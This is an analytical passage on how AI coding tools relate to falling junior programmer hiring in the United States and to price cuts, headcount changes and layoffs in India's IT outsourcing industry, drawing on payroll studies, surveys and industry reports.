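The earlier 16% figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34*. Programmers' median pay has also lagged, rising by 16% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 24.5% for the typical occupation, according to Wagedex, which republishes the bureau's data.

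The bureau projects that programming jobs will fall because companies will use AI and other technologies to automate repetitive programming, and because some of the more skilled work will move to other staff, such as developers. The second reason weakens the contrast in the table, because when an employer changes a programmer's title to developer, one occupation shrinks and the other grows, even though the person may do the same work. There are about 14 developers for every programmer, so people classed as developers probably write most American code.

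Programmer employment began falling long before language models. An archived edition of the bureau's *Computer Programmers* projected a 4% fall through 2016. A later edition projected a 7% fall from 2016 to 2026 and linked it to companies hiring in countries with lower wages. According to Fortune (2025), employment peaked at more than 700,000 jobs in the early 2000s and had fallen to about half that by 2025.

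The next table shows in more detail how programmer employment changed. It uses FRED's *Employed full time*, a series from the government's household survey that counts full-time employees who work as programmers. Its levels are not comparable with the job counts above.

| Year | Full-time programmers |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 689,000 |
| 2003 | 492,000 |
| 2009 | 431,000 |
| 2019 | 425,000 |
| 2021 | 387,000 |
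| 2022 | 422,000 |
| 2024 | 325,000 |
| 2025 | 352,000 |

About 79% of the fall in the number of employed programmers since 2000 had happened by 2022, and more than half of it came in the three years after the dot-com boom. The number then barely changed between 2009 and 2019. Whether the decline has sped up since ChatGPT depends on the starting year. The number fell by 5.9% a year from 2022 to 2025, but by 2.3% a year from 2021 to 2025, almost the same as the average from 2000 to 2022. Language models may have caused some of the recent losses, but they cannot explain most of the decline, which happened before ChatGPT appeared.

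The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) is not much help in judging the effect of AI, because it assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. The bureau warns that if technology advances much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". It projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, the most of any major occupational group, while computer and mathematical occupations will grow by 7.3%.

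### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on who is losing out comes from the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by exposure, using the β scores that GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues.

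Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the number had grown as fast in the most exposed groups as in the other three, they would have 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022. They have 89, which is 19% fewer. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers in exposed jobs show no comparable gap. These firms have not seen mass displacement so far. Their total employment rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed group grew by about 4%. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change among them hardly affects the total.

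The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people. Young people in exposed jobs left or lost those jobs less often than before, and the rate fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Suppose a company employs 100 people aged 22 to 25 and hires 25 new 22-year-olds every year, as many as turn 26. If it cuts its yearly hiring to 20 in late 2022 and dismisses nobody, it will have about 82 employees in that age group by mid-2026. Cutting hiring by a fifth is therefore enough to produce a gap close to the one in the data.

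Brynjolfsson and colleagues name software development and customer support among the occupations where employment of young workers has fallen. But their estimate for young workers hardly changes when they leave out every computer occupation, so young people in other exposed desk jobs have fared about as badly as young programmers. This fits the exposure scores, in which programmers rank only slightly above customer service staff.

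After ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for young software developers than for older ones, though the difference later shrank. Young developers' average pay would rise if companies mainly stopped hiring the lowest-paid juniors, so the faster growth doesn't necessarily mean that young developers became more valuable.

### Jobs where people hand the work to AI

In the payroll study, the researchers also tried to separate automation from augmentation, using Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. They compared occupations by both kinds of use at the same time.

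For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where automated use was one standard deviation higher. The gap was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Use that complements the worker had no clear relationship with employment growth for young workers, but was associated with about 2 points higher growth at ages 41 to 49. Newer records from Claude gave similar results.

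This payroll result is the most relevant to specified tasks, because people are more likely to hand over a task completely if they can describe it and check the answer. But the link is indirect. A person asking Claude for a program may be a shop owner rather than a programmer, and the main records are from early 2025, more than two years after the employment data start to diverge. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which draw on similar records, do not separate automation from augmentation.

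ADP hides the identity of firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't tell which employers had adopted AI and could only compare states. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most for their size, and fell least in the states that have barely adopted it. The states that use Claude most tend to be richer and more technical, and they differ from the others in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence of an effect of AI.

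Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used American résumés and job advertisements to compare companies that adopted AI with companies that did not, and found that fewer people were entering junior roles at the adopters. But companies already planning to shrink their junior staff may be more likely to adopt AI.

Evidence from Europe is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that researchers have found declines in the hiring of young exposed workers in both Britain and the United States, beginning in 2022. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard studied 11 occupations and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. These findings are compatible, because a company can hire fewer graduates without changing its current staff's pay or hours.

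### Did exposed workers earn more?

Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*. They used the government's monthly household survey from January 2010 to August 2025 and classed an occupation as exposed if the share of its tasks that appeared in records of Claude use was above the median.

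Chen and colleagues compared each exposed occupation with a mixture of unexposed ones, weighted so that the mixture had followed a similar path in earlier years. An ordinary difference-in-differences comparison would have been misleading, because unemployment in exposed and unexposed occupations was already moving differently before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, weekly earnings in exposed occupations rose by an average of $89 more than in the mixtures, in 2010 prices, while unemployment rose by only 0.2 percentage points more. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI made these workers more productive and that employers paid them more for it.

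The earnings figure has a serious problem. Until April 2024, the survey recorded anyone who earned more than $2,884 a week, or about $150,000 a year, as earning exactly that. It then began to record the highest earners at the average for the top 3%. A developer on $200,000 would have counted as earning $150,000 before the change and more after it, even without a raise. Exposed occupations are better paid, so the change would push up their measured earnings most. The paper mentions the new rule but describes no correction for it, and the sharp rise it reports came in 2024 and 2025.

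Having fewer juniors would also raise average earnings, even if nobody's pay changed. In an occupation with 20 juniors earning $1,000 a week and 80 experienced workers earning $2,000, the average is $1,800. With four fewer juniors, it rises to $1,833.

In payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew slightly more slowly in the more exposed jobs. Base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares, which are a large part of income for many software developers, so the study could have missed some gains.

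The low unemployment figure is easier to reconcile with weak junior hiring because the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never worked as a programmer therefore cannot be counted as an unemployed programmer. Unemployment by occupation is a good measure of whether experienced programmers are losing their jobs, and neither study finds any sign of a large effect there.

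### Interest rates, the hiring boom, taxes and offshoring

The effect of language models on software hiring is hard to measure because several other things could also have reduced hiring from 2022 onwards. The payroll study tests some of them by comparing occupations with similar exposure to each. The table shows, in percentage points, how far employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to language models fell behind the least exposed fifth. One column uses firms that ADP has followed since 2018, and the other uses firms it has followed since 2021.

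| What the comparison allows for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed the weak hiring on interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive to invest in projects that pay off years later, as much software does. Allowing for interest rates barely changes the gap, which kept widening after rates had stabilised and started to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, such as construction, so it may miss the effect on software companies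 that depend on investors' money.

The pandemic hiring boom does not seem to explain the whole decline. If technology companies hired too many people then, they would later hire fewer even without AI. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. A correction should have ended once the 13-point gain was gone, which had happened by November 2022, but relative employment then fell by about another 17 points. Leaving out technology firms also makes only a small difference.

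An American tax change that also took effect in 2022 stopped companies from deducting the full cost of developing software in the year they spent the money. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers could then owe tax despite having made no profit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the tax change cannot explain their results, because the results hold when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

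If the gap among young workers in general remains after the researchers remove programmers from the data, the tax change cannot explain the whole gap. But the tax change or the end of the hiring boom could still be the main reason that companies hired fewer young programmers. To rule out the tax change, someone would have to compare junior programmers at companies it hit hard with those at companies it hardly touched.

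Offshoring creates the same difficulty. A company that replaces ten junior developers in Chicago with ten in Bengaluru looks the same in American payroll data as one that replaces them with an agent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young people also weakened in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and file clerk, and conclude that outsourcing cannot be the only cause. But programming is easy to do from home and has been moving abroad for decades, so none of these studies can exclude offshoring as a reason for weak junior hiring in software. AI could also increase offshoring, if agents make it easier for a small team abroad to take over an unfamiliar system.

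Allowing for education changes the gap more than any other factor in the table. It roughly halves the gap for the firms followed since 2018 and reduces it by more than two-thirds for the others. After allowing for all three factors, the remaining gap is too uncertain to rule out zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. Or AI may be good at what people learn at university, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. The data do not show which explanation is right, so the gap that AI might explain could be 18 points or less than half that.

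Researchers also disagree about how much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring is due to remote work. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of it, perhaps because newcomers are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could and still found an effect of exposure to AI. The disagreement may come from the data, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records while Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

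Nationally, young people in exposed occupations may have fallen behind less than ADP's payroll data suggest, because ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. In the government's American Community Survey, young people in the most exposed occupations fell behind by 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 in the ADP data, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The two sources agree much better on professional, information and financial services, where many programmers work. The gap there was 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in the payroll data. Junior hiring has therefore probably weakened in software, though this is less certain for the economy as a whole.

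### From junior jobs to specified tasks

Companies often give new programmers small, well-described tickets because newcomers do not yet know the system. If agents now do those tickets, employers have less reason to hire juniors. That would be consistent with the fall in junior hiring, which is concentrated in jobs where people hand whole tasks to AI.

Payroll records contain a person's age, job title and pay, but not the tickets that person worked on, so they don't show whether a company that hires fewer juniors has automated small, specified tasks first. It might have done so, if an agent now fixes its small bugs. But it might instead have given agents to its senior developers, who then build whole features without juniors' help. Or it might have no agents yet, but expect to need fewer people in a few years and not want to train new ones.

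The difference between young and old workers is also ambiguous, because part of it may reflect who was already employed at the company when the work changed. Many experienced programmers do closely specified maintenance. If having closely specified tasks determined who loses work, some of them should be losing it too, but the payroll data show no comparable gap among older workers. This is probably because companies find it much easier not to hire someone than to dismiss someone. Hiring and dismissals have both been low across the American labour market recently, which hurts anyone who needs a first job.

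Researchers could run a direct test by following tickets instead of people. They would grade a company's tickets from before and after it adopted agents, and see which kinds stopped going to junior staff. Companies already have most of this information.

Even a clear answer for American juniors would not apply directly to offshore teams, because an agent must succeed more often to save money when it replaces lower-paid workers. In the earlier cost example with a $60 check, an agent that succeeds on 20% of difficult tickets would be cheaper than the coder in a rich country but more expensive than the one in India.

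## What happened in the offshore industry

Clients can use the prospect of cheaper code to bargain for lower prices, even where an agent is not yet cheaper than an Indian programmer. In India's outsourcing industry, prices have so far fallen faster than total employment. Vendors seem to be losing jobs in maintenance, testing and technical support, though much of the evidence comes from people in the industry rather than from published job counts.

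### Lower prices for the same work

In August 2026 Sandeep Kalra, who runs the mid-sized vendor Persistent Systems, told Reuters that clients were demanding the same work sooner and for 25 to 30% less. Jimit Arora of the advisory firm Everest Group called it "a desperate market for the service providers".

AI accounts for only part of the discount. The brokerage Nomura estimates that clients typically got 15 to 25% off when they renewed a contract before AI, and that they now save 25 to 40% (Webindia123, *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27*, 2026). The extra discount is about 10 to 15 percentage points. According to Nomura, the largest price cuts are in application development, maintenance and infrastructure services.

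Nomura estimates that these price cuts will lower vendors' revenue by 3 to 4% in the year to March 2027. Discounts run as high as 40%, but only some contracts come up for renewal each year. If clients renew a third of their contracts in a given year and get an extra 10 to 15 percentage points off, vendors' revenue will be 3.3 to 5% lower than it would otherwise have been. Nomura may have calculated its figure differently, and it is only one broker's estimate.

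The brokerage also expects the drag to start easing within two to three quarters, because much of the business has already been through one round of cuts. But clients could ask for a second round when agents improve.

Prices are a poor measure of how much labour AI saves, because a vendor may be giving up profit or betting on savings it has not yet made. Mohit Joshi, chief executive of Tech Mahindra, told analysts that some rivals were assuming productivity gains of 70 to 80% over five to seven years and guaranteeing prices. A 70% gain could mean that each employee does 70% more work, so the vendor needs 41% fewer people, or that the vendor needs 70% fewer people, so each remaining employee has to do more than three times as much. Infosys told analysts that it had walked away from contracts that were no longer economically viable.

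Some mid-sized Indian vendors are growing quickly. In April to June 2026, revenue rose by 16% at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, but by only 1 to 3% at the largest vendors, TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech. Reuters reports that a huge workforce is less of an advantage in winning contracts now that AI can do more of the tasks. Some of the work that the largest vendors have lost has therefore gone to other Indian firms rather than to AI agents.

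### Clients who no longer wait for renewal

Freelancers felt cuts almost at once, but a three-year contract can delay similar cuts for outsourcing firms. *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes companies that ask for 25 to 30% off before the renewal date, or for more work at the same price. The trend is clearest in software development, testing and application maintenance. Biswajit Maity, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says such renegotiations are becoming more common but are not yet widespread. Most involve large companies that can measure what AI has saved.

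If AI lets three engineers do the work of five, a client that pays by the hour will want to pay for three. With a 30% discount on the original price, the client pays for the equivalent of three and a half engineers, so the vendor keeps a quarter of the saving.

Maity expects the most pressure on contracts that charge by the hour, by the employee or by the ticket. A price per ticket makes sense when every ticket takes a person's time, but an AI agent can now reset a password or route a request with little or no human help. Once clients know this, they have little reason to keep paying the old price.

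Vendors are also accepting more risk. K. Krithivasan of TCS told Reuters that about 80% of the contracts in its finance, human resources and other business services segment now depend on measured results. A person familiar with the matter said that share had doubled since late 2023. The segment is mostly office work, so the figure may not apply to programming. In a cloud management deal with the German utility E.ON, HCLTech is paid nothing for the first year, and later payments depend on efficiency gains and other results. Cognizant agreed to split AI-related savings with Daimler Truck.

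Reuters says contracts are getting shorter because neither side knows what AI will be able to do in a few years, but Stanton Jones (2026), in *1H26 ISG Index Recap*, describes "larger, longer" contracts aimed at cutting costs. ISG, the advisory firm where Jones works, covers the wider technology services market, and Indian vendors are only part of it. Both could be right if companies sign one long contract to replace several vendors and keep their other contracts short.

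### Small deals and small tickets

Large contracts have made demand look healthier than it is. According to Business Standard's *Large TCVs mask weakness in small deals at leading Indian IT companies* (2026), TCS signed contracts worth $9.3 to $9.5 billion in most of its recent quarters, and $12 billion in one. But many of the industry's large contracts move work from several vendors to one at a very low price, which adds little to total demand. Phil Fersht of HFS Research says demand is weak for smaller optional work, such as application projects, consulting and data initiatives. Wipro's chief executive, Srini Pallia, agreed that small deals were harder to find but denied that they were a weakness for the company.

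This doesn't show that small tasks are automated first, because a small deal can involve large tasks. A consulting project can be small for TCS and still take months, with only a vague specification at the start, while bug fixes and password resets often come inside large support contracts. If only closely specified work were under pressure, consulting should be holding up better. AI is also only one reason for the decline, since wars and economic uncertainty have made clients cautious about optional spending.

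### Do the vendors employ more people or fewer?

India's five largest vendors added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). Other reports are hard to reconcile with that increase. The staffing firm Xpheno found that major technology companies had fewer IT and engineering staff, according to an October 2026 report in the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi. Business Today's *IT hiring falls to 28 month low* (2026) describes a shortage of openings, while IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026) describes rising demand, except for entry-level workers.

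Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things.

| Who reports it | What the figure counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest vendors | All their employees, April to September 2026 | +16,055 |
| Xpheno | IT and engineering staff at major technology companies, 2026 | −3% |
| TeamLease Digital, a staffing firm | New hiring in IT, over a year | −3% |
| Business Today | Active technology job openings, June 2026 | Lowest in 28 months |
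| IANS | Demand for technology work, over a year | +10% |

The two 3% falls are unrelated. TeamLease's is in hiring, and a company can hire fewer people than last year and still grow. Xpheno's is in headcount, so it conflicts more directly with the vendors' results. The five vendors employ more than a million people. If a million of them were IT and engineering staff and that group shrank by 3%, the vendors would have had to add about 46,000 people in other jobs, such as call handling and sales, to grow by 16,055 overall. That is possible, but Xpheno's count more likely also covers other companies or other months.

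The increase is also weaker than it looks. TCS told analysts that it had deliberately kept a larger bench, meaning employees who are waiting for a project. Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight expects the five vendors to add fewer than 30,000 to 40,000 people in the full year, which would be the fewest in a decade. Sangeetha G (2026) reports in *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* that the ratings firm Crisil expects little growth in headcount this year or next.

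A small net change in headcount can also hide large changes in who works for the vendors. At an attrition rate of 13% a year, firms with a million employees lose about 65,000 in six months. To grow by 16,000, they have to hire about 81,000. If the people who leave are manual testers and the recruits are data engineers, the mix of jobs changes quickly.

### The jobs that vendors are not refilling

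Neeti Sharma, who runs TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that companies are laying off more people than they hire as replacements in application maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support, and L1 and L2 support. Hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering roles is growing by about 16% a year, but the people who lose routine jobs may not have the skills for those roles.

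This is the most direct evidence from the offshore industry that closely specified work is going first. L1 agents follow a script and manual testers follow written steps, although the instructions for L2 support and fault fixes are less complete. The list also overlaps with the services where Nomura and Dhruvaraj report the most pressure on prices. But Sharma gave no figures for the losses, and Nomura and Dhruvaraj both list application development among the services under price pressure, though it is often less fully specified.

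The losses are greatest among people with five to 12 years of experience, whereas in the United States the shortfall is among the youngest workers. The staffing pyramid may explain the difference. In the earlier example, a mid-level engineer costs the vendor $30 an hour and a junior $15. If a junior with an agent can do the mid-level engineer's tickets, the vendor can halve its labour cost for that work by replacing the mid-level engineer with a junior. It would save less per person if it stopped hiring juniors instead.

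The largest vendors still recruit graduates. Infosys aims to hire 20,000 this year, and TCS expects to hire 25,000. But V. Balakrishnan, a former finance chief of Infosys, told Reuters that "the pyramid model is gone" because coding agents have removed the need for basic coding. If he is right, vendors should soon cut these targets sharply.

### How many people did TCS lay off?

According to Reuters, TCS is the only large Indian vendor to have announced mass layoffs since AI became widespread. Reuters puts the 2025 cuts at more than 12,000 jobs, while Business Standard puts them at nearly 20,000.

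The lower figure is the better one for layoffs. TCS's workforce shrank by more than 25,000 between April and December 2025, but SightsIn Plus' *IT hiring holds up in FY26 despite TCS job cuts* points out that this includes people who chose to leave. Ghosh reports in Entrepreneur India that the workforce fell by 11,151 to 582,163 between October and December. The figure of nearly 20,000 is probably also a net fall in headcount, which exceeds the number of layoffs when a company does not replace people who leave.

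The layoffs at TCS affected about 2% of its workforce. At an attrition rate of 13%, nearly 80,000 people would leave a company of that size in a normal year, so TCS could have shrunk by 12,000 people in about two months by not hiring. It has since grown for three quarters in a row.

Takeovers can also change headcount. Wipro added more than 8,500 employees in the year to March 2026, mostly because it bought another company and began a long-term contract with the British insurer Phoenix Group.

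### Did the more exposed firms hire less?

*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026), a preprint on 13 listed Indian IT firms, tests whether AI has slowed hiring. It measures each firm's exposure by averaging Eloundou and colleagues' scores across the firm's lines of business. After 2022, yearly net hiring at the highly exposed firms fell from 8.3% of their workforce to 3.1%. At the less exposed firms, which do engineering research and development, it stayed near 7.7%.

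The difference-in-differences estimate is much less striking. With all the data, hiring slowed by about 0.4 percentage points more at a firm one standard deviation more exposed than another, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. With only the better-quality data, the difference is about 3.9 points and statistically significant.

Some of the headcounts in the full set are estimates, which is a good reason to prefer the better data. But 13 firms are very few for this method, and one or two unusual firms could produce the result. The exposed vendors may also have hired the most during the pandemic boom, in which case they would have slowed their hiring anyway. An earlier wave of technology around 2016 had no similar effect on hiring, which modestly supports the idea that language models are different. The data end in fiscal 2025, before coding agents could do most of what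 they do now.

The World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025) uses far more data, but on job advertisements rather than employment. The advertisements were posted online in South Asia, mostly in India. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for business services jobs, which here include software and back-office work, grew 35% more slowly than those for other jobs, and the wages they offered fell by 8% relative to the others. Advertisements for entry-level jobs as exposed to AI as a software developer's grew 21% more slowly than those for entry-level jobs as exposed as an electrician's. There was no such gap for senior jobs.

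AI is unlikely to account for the whole 35%. The figure compares two broad groups of occupations, so it also includes the effects of anything else that hurt technology more than other work after 2022, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The weak demand for entry-level workers is hard to reconcile with Sharma's account of mid-career losses. But the two cover different periods, and large vendors recruit many graduates directly from colleges, so online advertisements may not include those jobs.

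A later study in the World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update* (2026) uses about 25 million job advertisements to compare individual firms. It estimates how much further advertisements fell after ChatGPT's release at a firm three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking than at one a quarter of the way up.

| Type of firm | Extra fall in advertisements |
|---|---|
| Local branches of foreign multinationals | 3.2% |
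| Suppliers to foreign companies | 1.5% |
| Purely local firms | 1.1% |
| All firms | 1.5% |

These effects are small, and probably a better guide to AI's early influence than the 35%. The World Bank converts the average into 200,000 lost openings out of 13 million, or about 1.5%. It also says it assumed AI affected only the most exposed quarter of firms, which had 11% of the openings. On that assumption, the loss would be about 21,000.

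### Work that clients take back

Clients can also use AI to do work themselves instead of sending it to a vendor. Industry executives told Reuters that they were losing some work entirely for this reason, though they did not say how much.

The World Bank's 2026 study offers an indirect test, measuring how exposed the foreign customers of 1,824 South Asian suppliers were to AI before ChatGPT. Suppliers with highly exposed customers later advertised about 10% fewer jobs than those with less exposed customers, in the same quarter-to-three-quarters comparison. The supplier's own exposure had a much smaller effect. The fall was 12% among suppliers whose jobs AI complements least, and there was no significant fall among those whose jobs it complements more.

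We would expect this if foreign companies were automating tasks they used to buy. The suppliers did not advertise more jobs requiring AI skills, so learning to use AI from their customers probably doesn't explain the staff cuts. But the study has no data on orders, and highly exposed customers may have been in industries that cut spending after 2022. The effect was also about as large for suppliers of manufactured goods as for suppliers of services, which is odd if the cause was customers automating their coding and office work.

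A client can also take work from a vendor without automating it, by moving it to a captive centre, which is an offshore office the client owns. The vendor loses a contract, but India may lose no jobs, and a developer could do the same work for a new employer. Falling employment at the vendors could therefore overstate the effect of AI.

However, captive centres do not seem to be making up for the vendors' weakness. People Matters' *Tech hiring remains weak; 27% drop in job openings reported* cites Xpheno figures showing that active openings in Indian technology were 27% lower in October, apparently of 2025, than a year earlier. IT services and software product companies led the decline, while captive centres and start-ups showed limited growth.

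Work may also move in the opposite direction, from captive centres to vendors. Nomura expects some large companies to sell their centres over the next one to two years to recover the money they invested. Such sales would increase the vendors' revenue and headcount without creating jobs.

### How revenue rises while routine jobs disappear

India's software exports have kept growing. They rose by 7.3% to $204.7 billion in the year to March 2025, according to the Reserve Bank of India's annual survey, whose results are reproduced in JKBFSL's *Exports of software services by Indian companies gain 7.3%* (2025). The bank contacted 6,766 companies, and the 2,206 that replied accounted for about 90% of these exports. Exports to the United States rose by 4.9% and those to Europe by 14.3%, so the American share fell from 54.1% to 52.9%, the bank reports. It began collecting figures for the year to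 March 2026 in June 2026, as it announced in *RBI launches Survey on Computer Software and Information Technology Enabled Services* (2026). The World Bank's quarterly data show that India's technology services exports were still growing in the third quarter of 2025.

*Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge 2026), a presentation by the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, describes this combination as an export surge with a hiring slowdown. It also refers to job losses among younger workers with upper-middle skills, but the data come from job advertisements, so they show weaker hiring rather than dismissals.

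Jones and Sarangan (2026), in *AI, Demand Uncertainty and the Headcount Question*, found a similar gap in IT and business services generally. Revenue rose by 9.4% between the end of 2022 and early 2026, while headcount stayed essentially flat. This can happen when AI takes over routine work. Suppose, for example, that a vendor has 100 employees and revenue of $5 million, a ratio close to ICRA's average for the large Indian firms. Over several years, AI reduces the labour needed for routine work by 30%, the price of that work falls by 27.5%, and clients order the same amount. Specialised work, such as connecting agents to old systems, grows by 45%.

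| Kind of work | Staff before | Staff after | Revenue before | Revenue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine maintenance, testing and support | 60 | 42 | $2.40 million | $1.74 million |
| Specialised work | 40 | 58 | $2.60 million | $3.77 million |
| Total | 100 | 100 | $5.00 million | $5.51 million |

Revenue rises by 10% and headcount stays the same, but 18 routine jobs disappear. From the totals alone, this vendor would look the same as one where AI had made every job slightly more productive. The result depends on specialised work growing quickly. If that work grew by only 20%, the vendor would have 90 employees and its revenue would fall by about 3%.

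Jones and Sarangan attribute the gap mainly to weak demand, low attrition and high utilisation rather than to AI. Utilisation is the share of employees' time that the vendor can bill to clients, so a vendor that raises it from 80% to 85% can do 6% more work without hiring anyone. General inflation could also account for part of the rise in revenue. Vasu goes further, saying that headcount at the large Indian vendors still moves largely in line with revenue.

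Exchange rates can exaggerate the gap between revenue growth and headcount. HCLTech's workforce fell by 3,292 in April to June 2026, while its revenue in rupees was 13.9% higher than a year earlier, according to ANI's *HCLTech Workforce Declines 3,292 in Q1* (2026). Reuters puts growth at the four largest vendors, including HCLTech, at 1 to 3%, apparently in dollars, so most of HCLTech's increase probably came from a weaker rupee.

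Subcontractors also help vendors grow without adding employees. TCS has hired more of them, partly to fill skill gaps. Stricter American visa rules have led vendors to hire more part-time workers locally.

### How offshore call centres compare

Call-centre work is useful to compare with coding because much of it is short, scripted and already offshore. According to the World Bank, job advertisements for call-centre agents in South Asia fell by 24% relative to those for machine operators after ChatGPT's release.

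AI could also take over calls without reducing offshore employment, if companies cut their most expensive staff first. Suppose a company has 100 call handlers in the United States and 100 in India, and a chatbot takes over a fifth of the calls, so the company needs only 160 people. If it keeps 50 in the United States and expands the Indian team to 110, its total staff falls by 20% while its Indian staff grows by 10%. The Indian team would be safe only while the company had more expensive jobs to cut elsewhere. The same could happen in software, since low wages give clients a reason to keep offshore teams for work that agents cannot yet do.
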